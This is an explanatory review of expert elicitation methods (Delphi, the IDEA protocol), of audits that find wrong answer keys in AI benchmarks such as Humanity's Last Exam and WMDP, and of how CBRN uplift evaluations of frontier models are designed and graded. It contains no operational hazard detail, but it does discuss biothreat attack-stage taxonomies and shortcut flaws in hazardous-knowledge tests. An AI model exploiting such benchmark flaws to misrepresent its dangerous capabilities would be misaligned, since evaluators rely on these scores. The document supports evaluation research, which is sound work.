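Dalkey tested whether revision improves accuracy by asking groups of mostly UCLA students to estimate quantities that could be checked in almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After the students saw the first-round summary and answered again, the group's median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse. This is good evidence that revision helps on average, but Dalkey admits that the improvement was small compared with how much the answers converged.

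A group can converge without learning anything. Suppose five bakers estimate what percentage of their loaves will go unsold. They answer 8, 10, 12, 20 and 40, and the true figure is 20. After seeing the median, 12, each baker moves halfway toward it, giving 10, 11, 12, 16 and 26. The range is now half as wide, but the median is still 12. The baker who was exactly right has moved to 16, and the average has fallen from 18 to 15, further from the true figure.

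Dalkey's groups usually did better than the bakery group, where the one person who kept their first answer was wrong. In Dalkey's groups, the people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, so when the others moved toward the middle, the group's average moved toward the more accurate members.

Dalkey describes two forces on each person, a strong pull toward the median and a much weaker one toward the true answer. In the first round, the average error grew roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers, so disagreement was a useful warning. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error. Agreement after several rounds therefore deserves less trust than the same degree of agreement at the start. When a group's first median was already very accurate, revision tended to make it worse.

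### What talking adds

Dalkey concluded that face-to-face discussion more often harms group estimates than helps them, but the experiments behind this are small. In one, two groups of five alternated between discussion and anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. In another, 23 people first revised their estimates after anonymous feedback, which improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then talked in groups of two or three and estimated again. Nine medians improved and eight got worse, so the conversations had almost no net benefit.

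In the third experiment, Campbell had students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that used whatever method they liked were more accurate on two. Afterward, all the groups met to discuss some of their forecasts. Discussion made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine. The Delphi groups may have had less room to improve, but nine cases are too few to be sure.

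In a test with a control group, Dalkey found that having Delphi participants share written reasons did not make their estimates more accurate. However, the participants were students guessing at quantities like the number of telephones in Africa, and they may not have had many good reasons to share. A virologist who has seen a procedure fail in a particular way knows something that colleagues may not. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites later research in which sharing information did improve Delphi-style forecasts. For specialist questions, I would not read much into Dalkey's negative result on its own.

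### Sackman's criticism and the replies

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and argued that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Organizers chose their experts unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complicated issues. The experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople. Above all, hardly anyone compared the results with an independent measure of the truth. Sackman recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments showed that it worked.

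Helmer called Sackman's review a vituperative attack based almost entirely on misconception, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. Sackman had conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi studies was "suggested, but not proven", since the review covered only part of the literature. Supporters could also point out that Delphi doesn't require consensus, and that RAND had already tested it on questions with known answers. But those tests mostly involved students answering almanac questions, so they provide little evidence about how well a panel can forecast weapons or technology decades ahead.

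In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. They compared it with statistical groups, in which members answer once without interacting and an analyst pools their answers. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

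These counts make it hard to argue that Delphi is worthless, but they don't show how large its advantage is, because a narrow win counts as much as a big one. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and that many omit details of the conditions. Sackman's complaint that outside checks are missing still applies to most practical uses, where nobody knows the answer.

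### The IDEA protocol

Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and others have developed the IDEA protocol, a version of Delphi that allows discussion but tries to avoid its harms. The name stands for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first research the question and answer privately. They then see each other's answers without names, discuss the evidence and what the question means, and privately answer again. An analyst combines the second answers mathematically. The experts should end up understanding the terms the same way, but nobody asks them to agree on the answer.

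For a quantity, the protocol uses a question with four steps. A baker estimating the percentage of unsold loaves would give:

1. the lowest plausible value, say 10
2. the highest plausible value, say 22
3. a best guess, say 14
4. how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two, say 60%

The limits come before the best guess because people who start with a single number tend to stay too close to it. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* had IDEA groups judge whether social science findings would replicate. It used only the first three steps, and it describes the format as a way to reduce overconfidence.

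The classical model tells experts how sure their range has to be, while IDEA lets them choose. The analyst therefore has to convert the ranges to a common level before combining them. The usual way is to stretch each side in proportion:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

new upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

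The analyst multiplies both distances by 1.5 to turn the baker's 60% range into a 90% range, which gives 8 to 26. This is an approximation, because the baker's real uncertainty may not grow linearly.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method in natural resource management with remote participants. Pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, but this doesn't show that discussion helped, because pooling first-round answers also improves accuracy. More relevantly, the feedback and revision stage removed ambiguities in the wording and further improved both individual and group estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA has also done well against prediction markets in early studies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to AI in *A Methodology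 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, using it to estimate the risk of cyberattacks.

### Panels on bioweapons and AI risks

The best-known Delphi on biological weapons began as advice to a program at the US Department of Homeland Security, which had to decide which biological threats to study in the laboratory, often with partial or contradictory intelligence. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2014-2015* (2015) describes the Delphi as a way to record both individual and group judgments about these threats. Crystal Boddie, Gary Ackerman, Gigi Gronvall and a colleague published the results in 2015.

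Researchers asked 59 experts which attackers and agents were most likely, whether intelligence agencies could anticipate an attack, and which biodefense experiments were appropriate. The experts did not reach a common view. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that participants trained as biological scientists often thought bioweapons use was less likely than the others did. Experts over 50 thought an attack more likely than younger ones did.

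Such splits make any average depend on who was invited. Suppose biologists put the probability of an attack at 20% and everyone else puts it at 60%. A panel of three-quarters biologists would average 30%, and a panel of one-quarter biologists would average 50%. The Delphi can't show which group is right. The biologists may know more about how hard it is to make a weapon, while the others may know more about who would want one.

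Many of the same researchers ran a related Delphi on laboratory studies of biological threats. Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, found support for doing this research under continued oversight, but concluded that experts still needed to discuss where to draw a "red line" around experiments that nobody should do. More recently, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* asked a panel of experts which hypothetical biological threats they found most concerning. The panel ranked natural outbreaks first, ahead of accidental and then deliberate releases of natural pathogens. This ranking may depend heavily on how the experts interpreted "concerning", because an expert could rank natural outbreaks first for being more likely while still thinking that a deliberate release would be worse.

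In the largest recent Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, give reasons, read other experts' responses and revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. The rounds were meant to bring out real disagreements and clear up those caused only by misunderstood definitions. On average, the experts gave a 21% probability that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if existing practices continued.

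The 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 15% to 28%. It describes uncertainty about the panel's average and does not mean there is a 95% chance that the real risk lies in that range. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind. Under the same heading, one expert could be estimating the probability of a costly cyberattack and another that of a pandemic.

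### Agreement and the answer key

Delphi is harder to apply to an answer key than to a survey of opinion, because each item needs a correct answer and not just a popular one. The experiments on revision also used numerical estimates, which an expert can move partway toward the group's, whereas an expert who gives way to the majority on a true-or-false statement has to switch answers.

Delphi rounds could still find faults in an answer key. Suppose the key to the flat loaf item gives scalding water as the cause, but one baker points out that old yeast would produce the same result. If the organizer passes this on, the others may realize that the item has two good answers. Hemming and colleagues' finding about ambiguous wording suggests that revision suits problems of this kind well. If the organizer left out the baker's reason, the others would see only that one person disagreed, and that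 person might switch to the majority's answer in the next round, leaving the panel unanimous about a faulty item.

First-round answers are worth keeping because experts give them independently. If 12 specialists independently choose the same explanation, their agreement is evidence for it, provided they haven't all learned the same mistake. If seven choose it at first and 12 do after seeing the vote, the five who switched add little evidence unless they can say what changed their minds. If experts still disagree after the wording is clear, another round may produce agreement, but an experiment is a better way to find out who is right.

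## Audits of expert-written answer keys

A panel can agree on a wrong answer key. Other specialists can check the key directly by working through the items again. The most detailed public audits cover ordinary science tests, because auditors can discuss those items openly. These audits give a rough idea of how often expert-written keys are wrong, and of how much the measured error rate depends on the auditors' methods.

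### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities wrote to challenge AI models. The organizers banned questions about weapons, but many cover biology and chemistry. As with CBRN tests, the answer key depends on the specialists who wrote and reviewed the questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes two audits of 200 questions each. When an auditor rejected an answer, the question's writer could reply. The final estimate was that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of questions. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the rate for the whole test could plausibly be from 10% to 20%. This is a rate of disagreement, not proven error, since the auditor may be wrong.

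FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a much higher figure. It combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% (±3.7 points) of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. After this criticism, Phan and colleagues had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%.

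Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting objections. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question. If one objection is enough to count a question as disputed, their figure rises from 18% to 25%, which is close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. If three reviewers each wrongly reject a sound answer 5% of the time, independently, at least one of them will object to 14% of the sound answers, but two or more will object to only 0.7%. However, a majority rule misses real errors that only one reviewer knows enough to notice.

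The two groups also looked for different things. FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with peer-reviewed papers. Such a conflict is a good reason to suspect an answer, but papers can be wrong or out of date, and a specialist may know something from laboratory work that nobody has published. Replies from a question's author can correct a hasty auditor, but a confident author might also talk an auditor out of a valid objection. The remaining difference, between 15.4% for the whole test and 18% for the biology, chemistry and health subset, is small enough to be chance.

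Some of the errors probably come from how the organizers collected the questions. Reviewers had at most five minutes per question, and The Decoder notes that they didn't have to fully check the answer's accuracy. The organizers also rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, and this kind of filter raises the share of wrong keys in any test. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong keys, and models solve 76 of the 95 sound ones. The filter removes those 76 but keeps all five faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer to one of them is marked wrong. Five of the remaining 24 questions then have wrong keys, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 21%.

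*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recheck of HLE and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, the team compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and its own experts made the final decision. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

These numbers don't mean that three-quarters of the keys are wrong, because the team accepted a question unchanged only if it found no serious ambiguity. Also, 10 of its 19 defect categories concern the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was faulty. Part of that gain could be circular, because models also suggested repairs. Zhai and colleagues treated those suggestions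 only as supporting evidence, but experts who see a model's answer may still become more likely to agree with it.

### The physics audit

Physicists who used the latest models in their work found them much more capable than test scores suggested. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Yale, investigated this discrepancy in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions in HLE. The benchmark's grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physics PhD students then decided whether the question or its answer key, the grader, or the model was at fault. The team did the same for samples from three other physics tests, though with only one attempt per question on two of them.

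| Test | Failed questions | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where software compares formulas by fixed rules. On one PHYBench question, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. HLE uses a language model as its grader, and almost all of its faults were in the questions and keys.

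After the team dropped the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. The smaller number of questions is enough to explain the whole rise, because 47.3% of 202 is about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116. If the reviewers had dropped 86 of the 98 failed questions at random, the score would have risen by a similar amount.

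So the higher score isn't separate evidence that the keys were wrong. The claim that they were wrong depends on the reviewers, who often disagreed. Two students independently reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and gave different verdicts on 24 (29%). Because most verdicts were "benchmark error", two reviewers would often have agreed by chance. The published counts imply a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of at most about 0.36, which is low. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. Before deciding, the students also saw the key, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, any of which could have influenced them.

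Even so, the main finding probably holds. Only 13 of the 24 disagreements were about whether the test or the model was at fault; the rest were about whether the test or the grader was. If the model was at fault in all 13 cases, at least 73 of the 98 failures would still be due to faulty questions or keys. Ansari and colleagues also report that in many cases the model had reached a correct solution that the key contradicted.

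Taken at face value, 86 faulty questions out of 202 is an error rate of at least 43%, far above the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimated for HLE as a whole. Physics may have more errors than other subjects, and the Yale team counted any missing assumption as a fault if a reader couldn't infer it. The true rate could be higher, because nobody rechecked the 104 questions where the model's answer matched the key, and a model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author.

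A second part of the audit avoids this selection problem because specialists checked every question, whether or not a model had failed it. It covered CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter theory (the physics of solids and liquids) written by researchers in the field. The specialists had to sketch their own approach to each question before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 of them and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This comparison is fairer than the one for HLE-Physics because 49 of the 50 questions remained. However, each question had only one reviewer, and a repair that states a missing assumption can also make a question easier.

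Different auditors can also find different numbers of faults in the same test. The Yale team checked 56 of the 70 research-level physics challenges in CritPt and judged 21 faulty. Anthropic had experts review the test separately and corrected 31 problem statements.

### Choosing what to recheck

Specialists' time is expensive, so auditors have to decide which items to check and how. Checking a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate for the whole test. Checking only answers marked wrong finds more errors per hour, but it can't give that estimate and will miss faults that raise scores.

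*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) describes a bioengineering test that 22 research groups wrote together. It originally had 380 multiple-choice questions. After running the models, the organizers pooled 40 of the questions on which models had done best and worst. Experts from other groups reviewed these without knowing which kind each was, so they couldn't assume that a question was faulty just because models had failed it. The reviewers flagged 21 of the 40, and the organizers withheld those from the results.

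More than half of these 40 questions were faulty, a strikingly high share given that the authors' own groups and a central team had already reviewed them. But the 40 were the questions most likely to have problems, so their fault rate is weak evidence about the other 340. If none of the 340 were faulty, the overall rate would be 5.5%. If they had the same rate as HLE, about 50 more faulty questions would still be in the test.

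Another approach is to have experts answer the questions without seeing the key. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this with 600 of its 1,180 multiple-choice questions, which ask why a chemical structure has a particular effect. Language models wrote the questions, but took the correct explanations from published papers. Eight chemists each answered all 600, and at least five chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of them. If all eight had guessed among the four options, five or more would have picked the keyed answer only about 3% of the time, so this is good evidence for most of the keys.

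The remaining 6%, or 36 questions, may be faulty or just difficult. The 94% figure could also be too high for a typical test, because a model judge had removed 84 weaker candidates before the chemists saw any questions. A question could also count toward the 94% even if as many as three of the eight chemists rejected its answer key.

After answering, the chemists read the supporting passage from the paper and rated each question. Each of the 600 questions averaged at least 4 out of 5, including the 36 on which fewer than five chemists had picked the answer in the key. The passages may have convinced the chemists, but people also find it easier to accept an answer they are given than to reach it themselves. An audit in which reviewers see the key first may therefore miss errors that blind answering would catch.

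Models can also audit answer keys. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical tests, then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the keys for 612 of them. These were all 107 questions that every model had missed, all 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. Claude was not told which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each objection.

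Of 136 objections, 125 stood. They covered 65 questions that every model had missed, 60 that divided the best models, and none that every model got right. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The only change in the ranking was that one of two tied models moved ahead of the other.

A stable ranking is more reassuring for choosing between models than for testing dangerous capabilities, where the decision often depends on whether a model has passed a fixed threshold. A faulty question that every model misses lowers all the scores equally, so the ranking doesn't change but every model looks less capable than it is.

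No clinician checked the 125 objections, and Nananukul and Kejriwal present them as questions that need review. The auditing model may share mistakes with the models it was checking, since they probably learned from many of the same texts. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight of the 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the key. That could mean the key is wrong, or that these models learned the same error.

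### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and scientific disputes

An audit that reports a single error rate combines problems that need different fixes. Sometimes the key is simply wrong. One HLE physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities, each equal to one minus a cosine. Neither can be negative, so their ratio can't be either, but the key was −√2. The question writer had the right formula but slipped in the last step, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. No expert would defend the original key once the mistake was spotted.

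In other cases, the question has more than one reasonable reading. One question in UGPhysics is whether weaker friction could ever bring an object on a spring back to its resting position sooner. The key's answer is no, which is right if the object has to come to rest there without overshooting. But with weaker friction, the object can sometimes reach that position sooner and then swing past it. The model answered yes, and the reviewer agreed. Adding a few words to the question would have made either answer clearly right.

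Ambiguity seems to be more common than plain error. The model auditor rejected 125 medical keys, rating 22 as wrong and three as outdated. In 37 cases another option was just as defensible, and the other 63 questions were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Better wording can't resolve a real scientific dispute, in which informed specialists may read a question the same way and still disagree about what the evidence supports. Some questions in PubMedQA, one of the four medical tests, come close to this. They ask whether a study's abstract supports a claim, and the answer can depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Zhai and colleagues put HLE questions with unresolved expert disagreement in their uncertain group, along with questions that needed expertise the team lacked, and labeled each with the reason.

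The three problems also affect scores differently. When the key is wrong, a model with good knowledge of the subject will nearly always lose the mark. When a question has two reasonable readings and nothing indicates which one the author meant, the model will lose the mark about half the time. When the answer is disputed, the mark depends on whether the model's answer matches the author's position, which may have little to do with the model's knowledge of the subject.

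### How key errors cap a score

Suppose 15% of the items in a test have wrong keys. Someone who answers every item correctly will match the key on the other 85% and get a score of about 85%. More generally, let e be the share of items with wrong keys, a the share of sound items that a model gets right, and m the share of faulty items on which it happens to match the wrong key:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

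A flawless answerer has a = 1 and m = 0, so its score is 1 − e. The table shows the effect on a test with a fixed 80% threshold, for a model that never matches a wrong key.

| Items with wrong keys | Score of a flawless answerer | Sound items a model must get right to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 15% | 85% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |

If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that can correctly answer 90% of the items with correct keys would score 76.5% and stay below the threshold. A developer could wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If scores level off at 85% because of the wrong keys, a developer could also mistake this for a limit of the models.

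Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong test-takers most. Someone who guesses on four-option questions will score about 25% whether the keys are right or wrong. Wrong keys therefore narrow the gap between expert and novice scores.

Wrong answer keys distort a threshold less when it is based on human scores. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for VCT come from the scores of virologists who answered the same items, so wrong keys would have lowered the virologists' scores as well as the model's. This corrects only part of the error if the experts and the model match wrong keys at different rates, for example because the experts learned the same mistake as the item's author.

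Items with several true statements are especially likely to have faulty keys, because one wrong judgment invalidates the whole item. If experts classify each statement correctly 98% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a faulty key is about 8% for an item with four statements and 18% for an item with ten.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the textbook-style test of hazardous knowledge, is public, so outsiders can examine it. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions. Developers still use it, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open models. The model with 86% missed 14% of the questions, so at most 14% of the keys can be wrong, unless the model also matched some wrong keys because it had learned the same errors or found the keyed answer in some other way.

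A model can often find the keyed answer without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing hazardous knowledge from training data, describes a test in which three models saw only the answer options. All three picked the keyed answer on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 32%. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. Removing the 405 items left a subset of 868.

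Some clues to the correct answer are very simple. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25% by chance. Options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. One small model chose "All of the above" even when it was listed first, with no options above it.

However, a model that answers without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options instead of relying on a shallow clue. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only option connected with drinks. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer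 it. Only the first case shows a serious flaw in the item. In the medical study, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the options alone, and a check of 120 successful reconstructions suggested that most came from ordinary inference rather than memory. So 32% is probably an upper estimate of the share of WMDP-Bio items that those three models could all answer from shallow clues.

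These items have a construct validity problem even if their keys are accurate, since a model can get them right without the knowledge they are supposed to test. Shortcuts raise scores and wrong keys lower them. In a test with both, the two effects may roughly cancel out, but the total score would still be a poor measure of what the model knows. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, which would also inflate scores.

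For most CBRN tests, outsiders can't audit the answer keys. Builders keep the items and keys private because publishing them could spread hazardous information and let future models train on the answers. Outsiders therefore don't know how many of the keys are wrong, whether the errors are concentrated in the hardest items, or how often specialists disagree about the science. It is also usually unclear whether reviewers solved the items before seeing the key.

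Faulty keys make high but imperfect scores hard to interpret. The best models miss about 42% of the items in VCT. If 15% of its keys were wrong and the models missed all of those items, faulty keys would account for more than a third of the apparent mistakes. No public evidence shows that VCT has that error rate, and the virologists' peer review may have caught many problems. HLE's error rate could overestimate the rate in a carefully reviewed test, or underestimate it in a test of tacit laboratory skills, where an auditor often can't look up the answer.

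## How experts build and grade CBRN tests

Many CBRN tests have no answer key for an audit to check, because they require long answers or whole plans that specialists grade afterward. These tests rely on expert judgment both to choose the questions and to grade the answers.

### From a list of tasks to a set of questions

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework starts from a list of what an attacker would have to do. Two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, developed the framework for bacterial agents. Its lead author, Gary Ackerman, also worked on the 2015 Delphi study of bioweapons.

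*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of building a benchmark. Ten biosecurity experts commented on a draft outline of an attack, and the team turned it into nine broad categories, such as acquisition and production, with 27 elements. The same experts listed 117 tasks. Then 15 people wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. Eight of the 15 had little or no technical background in biology, because novices ask different questions from microbiologists. If the subject were bread, a category might be making the dough, a task getting it to rise, and a question how warm the water should be.

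The writers produced 2,991 questions. Ackerman's team dropped those that people could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

Scoring groups of questions separately can show differences between models that a total score doesn't. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that take a test of 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One gets four right in every group and scores 40. The other gets every question right in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. If the groups were stages of an attack, the second model would be no help with half of them. Whether that makes it less dangerous than the first depends on which stages the attacker could manage alone.

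The experts' list of tasks isn't enough to decide how many questions each subject should get. Acquisition and production account for 40% of the 1,361 questions and the smallest category for 2%, mostly because of how many tasks the experts listed for each. Acquisition and production therefore affect the overall percentage most, whether or not they are the hardest steps for an attacker.

The list may also have gaps. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no participant had planned or carried out a biological attack, so the participants had to reason from past cases. The researchers recommend combining such tests with red teaming, in which people play the attacker. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a paper on the vulnerabilities of AI systems for biology research, criticizes the framework for being organized mainly around tasks and having no explicit scale for how far a misuse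 attempt has escalated.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage. The researchers collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from writers, red-team exercises and existing tests, and kept 1,010. A prompt qualified only if a person with ordinary search tools couldn't easily answer it. The selection therefore takes into account what people can already do with public tools, whereas a typical quiz only measures whether the model knows the answer.

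Test builders need to repeat this kind of selection as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology tests were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks.

### Grading answers without a key

The finished set is called the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used it to test an unnamed open model and had 15 experts grade 942 answers. Each expert graded roughly 200 to 400 answers, which works out to three to six ratings per answer. They rated accuracy, completeness and danger to the public from 0 to 10, novelty from 0 to 5, and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer from 0 to 100.

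The wording of the last scale is inconsistent. The paper defines it as the chance that a general user would accept the answer, but the scale is worded as how likely the expert would be to accept it. The two can differ, because an expert who spots a mistake would reject an answer that a novice might use.

To combine the ratings, the team took the median for each answer on each scale, discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and recalculated the median. Ackerman and colleagues mention a Delphi process as a slower alternative. They report that discarding ratings moved the medians by less than 2%. But medians are insensitive to extreme values, so this small change doesn't show that the experts agreed. The paper doesn't include the number of discarded ratings or any measure of agreement.

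The definition of a worrying answer made much more difference. On average, answers scored 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. If a worrying answer is one that scores at least 6 for danger, or at least 6 for both accuracy and completeness, then 47.6% of answers were worrying. If it must score at least 6 on all three scales, the share falls to 10.0%. The 47.6% figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown under the same heading gives 76% to 94% for every category, and an overall share can't be lower than all of its parts.

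### Two studies from 2024

Judging a whole plan is harder than judging one answer. For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams write plans for a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Four biology experts scored the biological feasibility of the plans from 1 to 9, and four security experts scored their operational feasibility.

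RAND combined the two scores by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

√(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37

An ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean penalizes a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other, which makes sense if an attack needs both.

RAND calls its grading a Delphi method, but it lacked the anonymity that Dalkey considered important. The experts first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had scored it lowest explained why, and then the expert who had scored it highest did the same. The others added new points, and everyone then submitted a final score.

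The main comparison covered 12 of the 15 teams. Plans written with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). With so few teams, this is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

Average scores were more than half a point lower after the panel's formal meeting, a larger change than the one associated with access to a model. The experts may have pointed out real flaws to each other, or the lowest scorer may have influenced the rest by speaking first. RAND's design can't separate these explanations. One extra team joined late, so only four experts scored its plan and the panel didn't discuss it at the meeting. The plan received the highest score of all 15, 5.24, but a drop of half a point would have put it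 behind a plan that scored 5.11.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that reducing text to numbers loses information. No plan in the RAND study scored well enough to seem likely to succeed, but the plans may have had different faults, and some faults are much easier to fix than others.

OpenAI's early-warning study from the same year had more participants, 50 experts and 50 students. In a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list it as a randomized trial of GPT-4 that found at most mild uplift. The effect was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter threshold for each comparison because some will look significant by chance. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and colleagues say that OpenAI's evaluations had no control group or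 randomization, which contradicts the table.

### The Amazon and Nemesys study

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes Amazon's first, small-scale trial of expert grading. Three experts marked a model's answers to 120 prompts without seeing each other's scores or other identifying details. Direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nobody answered the same prompts with public tools alone, so these marks couldn't measure uplift.

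The study by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, includes such a comparison and covers all four CBRN fields. Its 527 participants were novices. For every field except nuclear, they had to have taken at least one college-level course in a related subject without completing a degree in it.

The first group planned with only public tools on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The second group planned with only public tools and then stopped, and the third had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues compare the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans to measure "generative" uplift, or help with writing a plan from scratch. They compare the first group's original and revised plans to measure "revisionist" uplift. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, some of any improvement in the revised plans could come from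 the extra four hours.

The 67 graders didn't know which plans involved the model. Participants used it under a false name, and staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. Technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated whether the attacker could carry out the practical side and whether the authorities would intervene. Both groups also gave probabilities for the whole plan.

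Graders had to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so that one bad step didn't lower the marks for everything after it. Technical experts were also instructed not to penalize short bullet points if they were fairly sure the participant could have added detail with more time. This is fair to people under time pressure, but it makes graders guess what a participant knew and didn't write down.

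Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan. If scores differed by at least three points on the 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert joined as an adjudicator. The team then averaged each plan's four to six ratings.

An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale, in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons. In a separate test, experts judged whether the model-assisted material reached the level of instruction an experienced teacher with a PhD could give.

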